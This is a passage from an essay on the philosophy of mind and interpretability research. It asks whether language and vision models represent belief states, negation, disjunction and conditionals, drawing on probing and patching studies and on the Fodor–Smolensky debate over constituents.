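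Those models were trained only on digits from the process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) simply gave six ordinary language models long sequences from 40 such processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states, with best *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the relevant part of the activation with the correct belief state left the predictions about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated one made them much worse. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on two interacting processes has separate belief states for each, with *R*² of at least 0.992.

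It is less clear whether this happens when models process ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that in the original experiments the hidden process determines the whole language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a triangle can also appear when several features divide one variable between them, without any mixture of possibilities. This is the earlier ambiguity between "red or blue" and "partly red, partly blue".

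The way a state updates can resolve the ambiguity. If it moves to one corner when new evidence rules out the other, it represented both as possibilities. The experiments on artificial sequences provide good evidence of such states. The network would still need further operations to negate a whole belief state or use it in a conditional, as with the herder's probabilities over maps.

### Captions with "no"

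The model CLIP gives a vector to each image and each caption, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and similar models on choosing the correct caption for an image from four options. On one set of images, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption described what was in the image, but only 3% of the time when it described what was absent. Random guessing would give 25%. The models often chose captions that said a clearly visible thing was absent, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog. A model that matches the word "dog" to the dog and ignores "not" would make this mistake. Larger models of the same type did no better.

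*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) nevertheless finds that a linear probe at the fourth layer of CLIP's text encoder can distinguish negated captions from the originals at least 99% of the time. This is weak evidence by Garg's standard, because only the negated captions contain a negative word, and the probe may have found only that word. Together, the two results illustrate how a state can contain information that has little effect on the output.

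Alhamoud and colleagues reduced this failure by training CLIP further on millions of negated captions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions improved by 28% according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its introduction. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 models that answer questions about images and found that they also had serious trouble with negation. Performance first fell and then rose as the models got larger.

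### How language models process "not"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested six open language models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models scored between 92% and 97% on prompts without negation but only 45% to 58% on negated ones. For example, they might complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet adding the negation shifted the relative scores of two candidate answers toward the correct one at least 95% of the time.

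Much of the difficulty with negated prompts came from later layers. Attention heads in language models move information from one word's position to another's. When Zhou and colleagues stopped the later heads from doing this, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These heads had apparently made words that usually go with "fly" more likely, whatever else the sentence contained.

They then traced the successful part of the process in two of the models. In early layers, attention moves information about "not" to the position of the phrase it negates. By the fourth layer, a single direction separates negated phrases from the others almost perfectly. Some later step has to combine "not" with the particular phrase, because adding this direction to the phrase's vector can't be the whole explanation. If "not" contributed the same amount to each possible answer whatever phrase followed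 it, a contribution that raised "solid" relative to "gas" after "not a gas" would also do so after "not a solid".

Zhou and colleagues found this step in the middle layers. For more than 80% of the prompts, the attention output there promoted words related to the negated phrase as a whole, such as "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". For more than 30%, it suppressed words related to the phrase without "not", such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe".

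"Solid" and "America" are contraries of "gas" and "in Asia" rather than their negations, since something not in Asia may be in Africa. In this respect the models resemble a picture, which can rule out a river only by showing something else. But they produce suitable alternatives for whatever phrase comes up, including "not biodegradable" and "not open source", which is more flexible than a fixed pair such as "present" and "absent". The prompts all had much the same form, so they do not test whether the models can represent "not both A and B".

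These models were fairly small. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) notes that newer, larger models handle negation better, but that their internal mechanisms remain opaque.

### Truth with and without "not"

Researchers test whether "not" affects the evaluation of a whole claim with truth probes, which are trained to separate the activations for true sentences from those for false ones. Several early probes trained on sentences without "not" failed on negated sentences, which suggested that the probes had detected something other than truth.

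Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether truth probes trained on affirmative sentences also work on negated ones depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the probes classified nearly all the true negated sentences as false and the false ones as true. From the middle layers on, they worked for both kinds.

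A natural explanation is that the early state registers whether the city and the country belong together, as if it mapped the sentence without "not". Paris and Australia do not belong together, so the probe classifies "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. The later state reflects the truth of the whole sentence, so the model must have combined the match or mismatch with "not" somewhere in between. Both patterns are about equally strong at layer 12, which explains why earlier researchers who studied that layer took both to be permanent features of how models represent truth.

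Wording is unlikely to explain the later success. Garg found that a program trained on the wording of sentences about cities, with and without "not", did no better than chance on negated sentences about Spanish translations. Probes trained on a model's activations for the same sentences were right 96% to 99% of the time. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements also work on statements joined by "and" or "or", although in one model they barely worked on negated statements for one of five topics.

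Still, a state that tracks the truth of "Paris is not in Australia" might mean only "correct". The evidence shows that "not" affected this state in the right way, but it doesn't show whether the model also has a state that means "Paris is not in Australia".

### "Or" and "if"

There is less evidence about disjunctions and conditionals. Chen and colleagues gave four models problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where "¬" means "not". The models answered between 64% and 87% of problems correctly when the facts came first. Disrupting the facts did the most damage in early layers, disrupting the formula in middle layers, and disrupting the question in late layers. This order was the same when the formula came before the facts.

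They also used activation patching, which copies part of the activation from a run with one answer into a run with the other. Copying the activation at the end of a fact or a formula had a large effect, but copying it at the position of "or" had almost none. This result doesn't show that the models don't use "or", because the two runs had the same formula and differed in a fact, such as whether B was true, so the patch never replaced "or" with a different connective. Replacing "or" with "and" in one of the runs would be a better test.

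A problem of this kind also gives the truth values of A and B, so the model only has to compute a truth function from them, which a few of McCulloch and Pitts's units could do. In the cup tasks, by contrast, the animal has to start from "A or B" without knowing which is true.

Work on "if" comes closer to showing a network using a connective. *A Implies B* (2024) traces a simple problem with conditionals through models with up to 27 billion weights. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, some attention heads find the relevant rule, others move information, and others process it and select the answer. On this account, the conditional is a separate item that the model looks up and combines with a fact, as an Aristotelian system would. But the conditional is a sentence in the prompt, and the model might not be able to form and store one internally.

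### Whether vectors can have logical constituents

In "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988), Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A language of thought explains this, because both thoughts contain the same symbols in different positions. It also explains why people who accept "A and B" can infer A, since a symbol for A is part of the premise. In a network with one unit for "A and B" and another for A, engineers can connect the first unit to the second, but they could just as easily connect it to a unit for C.

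Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks cannot explain systematic thought if their states have no constituents. If the states do have constituents, they argued, the networks merely show how a brain might carry out the operations of a language of thought.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that vectors can have constituents of a different kind. His method, published in full in 1990, multiplies each number in an item's vector by each number in a vector for its position, then adds the results for all the items. Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), the position after "if" is (1, 0) and the position after "then" is (0, 1). Then A after "if" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B after "then" is (0, 0, 0, 1). Their sum, (1, 0, 0, 1), represents "if A, then B", while "if B, then A" is (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding the vectors for A and B without their positions would give (1, 1) for both sentences.

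Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that A is not really present in (1, 0, 0, 1). When someone writes "if A, then B", the "A" is on the paper and can have effects of its own. The network contains only the four levels of activity, from which we can calculate A. They concluded that A cannot explain what the network does, because it isn't there.

They were right that arithmetic alone doesn't give a vector constituents, since any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. The marks on the robot's tape could also be matched with objects in many ways, and the robot's wiring determined which one applied. A network's weights can likewise determine how a vector divides into constituents. When researchers add the direction for one disc to a vector in the Othello network, the later layers respond as if only that disc had changed. So a constituent,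 like italics in Jumblese, can have effects without being a detachable part.

Current language models complicate the debate because they have a separate activation vector for each token. The word "or" in a prompt has its own position, as it does on paper. But unlike written words, these vectors change with their surroundings. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studies sentences in which a country appears twice among the alternatives, and finds by patching that models represent the two occurrences differently, depending on their contexts. Smolensky made a similar claim in the 1980s, when he argued that coffee in a cup would be represented differently from coffee in a can.

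Vectors can thus have logical constituents, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular network's vectors do. The board directions are good candidates for constituents, though none is logical. The direction for "not" is the best candidate for a logical constituent, but the models' frequent mistakes suggest that they apply it less systematically than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought people apply "not".

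### Training as a method of projection

The wiring that engineers gave Sellars's robot determined what its tape pictured. Nobody connects a trained network's states to squares or cities by hand, but training sets the weights that determine how each state arises and what it leads to. To that extent, training supplies a method of projection.

Feedback during learning can also supply a standard of correctness because, on Shea's account, it can give a system a task function, much as natural selection can. The Othello network's task is to predict legal moves, and it succeeds because certain states correspond to the discs on the board. If one of these states represents a disc as the wrong colour and this leads to an illegal move, the state is a mistake in the same sense as the pond creature's snap at a pellet.

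Editing a state to change one disc alters several predictions together, as the rules of Othello require, even on boards that never occur in play. This makes it less plausible that the states represent only which moves are legal next, as one might suppose because training rewarded nothing else.

However, the Othello network seems to use this map for only one job, producing legal moves, whereas a buffalo can use a single map both to find water and to avoid lions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers gave trained networks small amounts of new data to see whether they would generalize according to the state of the board. The Othello networks did this poorly, although they produced legal moves nearly 100% of the time.

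Training also leaves part of the mapping undetermined. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and keeps every legal game legal. A state that we match with square C5 would therefore fit F4 just as well if we rotated all the other squares too. We can't use the network's success at predicting legal moves to choose between the two matchings, just as we couldn't use the distances between four points in a rectangle to tell which was the fly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds "bridge principles" to its account, including the convention that maps each move token to a square. People supply that convention. The robot doesn't need one, because its sensors and wheels connect the tape to one particular hut.

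It is also unclear what the Othello networks picture. Li and colleagues trained one on championship games, in which people had moved real discs, and another on computer-generated games, which involved no discs. The probes were more accurate for the second network, with an error rate of 1.7% compared with 9.4% for the first. But if a picture requires objects that helped to cause it, there is less reason to say that the second network pictures anything outside a computer, even though its board is more accurate. The case is stronger for the vectors for cities, because actual cities influenced the texts and the cities' irregular arrangement rules out most alternative matchings.

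Connectives don't stand for objects that a state could map, so training would have to give a state the right role in inference. Training on text provides some of the necessary feedback, since a model that ignores "not" will sometimes predict the wrong word, but it also reinforces shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues tested a model called OLMo-2 at successive stages of its training and found that accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. A likely reason is that most sentences that mention birds and flying link the two, and relatively few of these sentences contain "not". Training would then have given functions to both the shortcut of associating birds with flying and the mechanism for negation. When such a model completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", the part that handles "not" may be working properly while another part overrides it.
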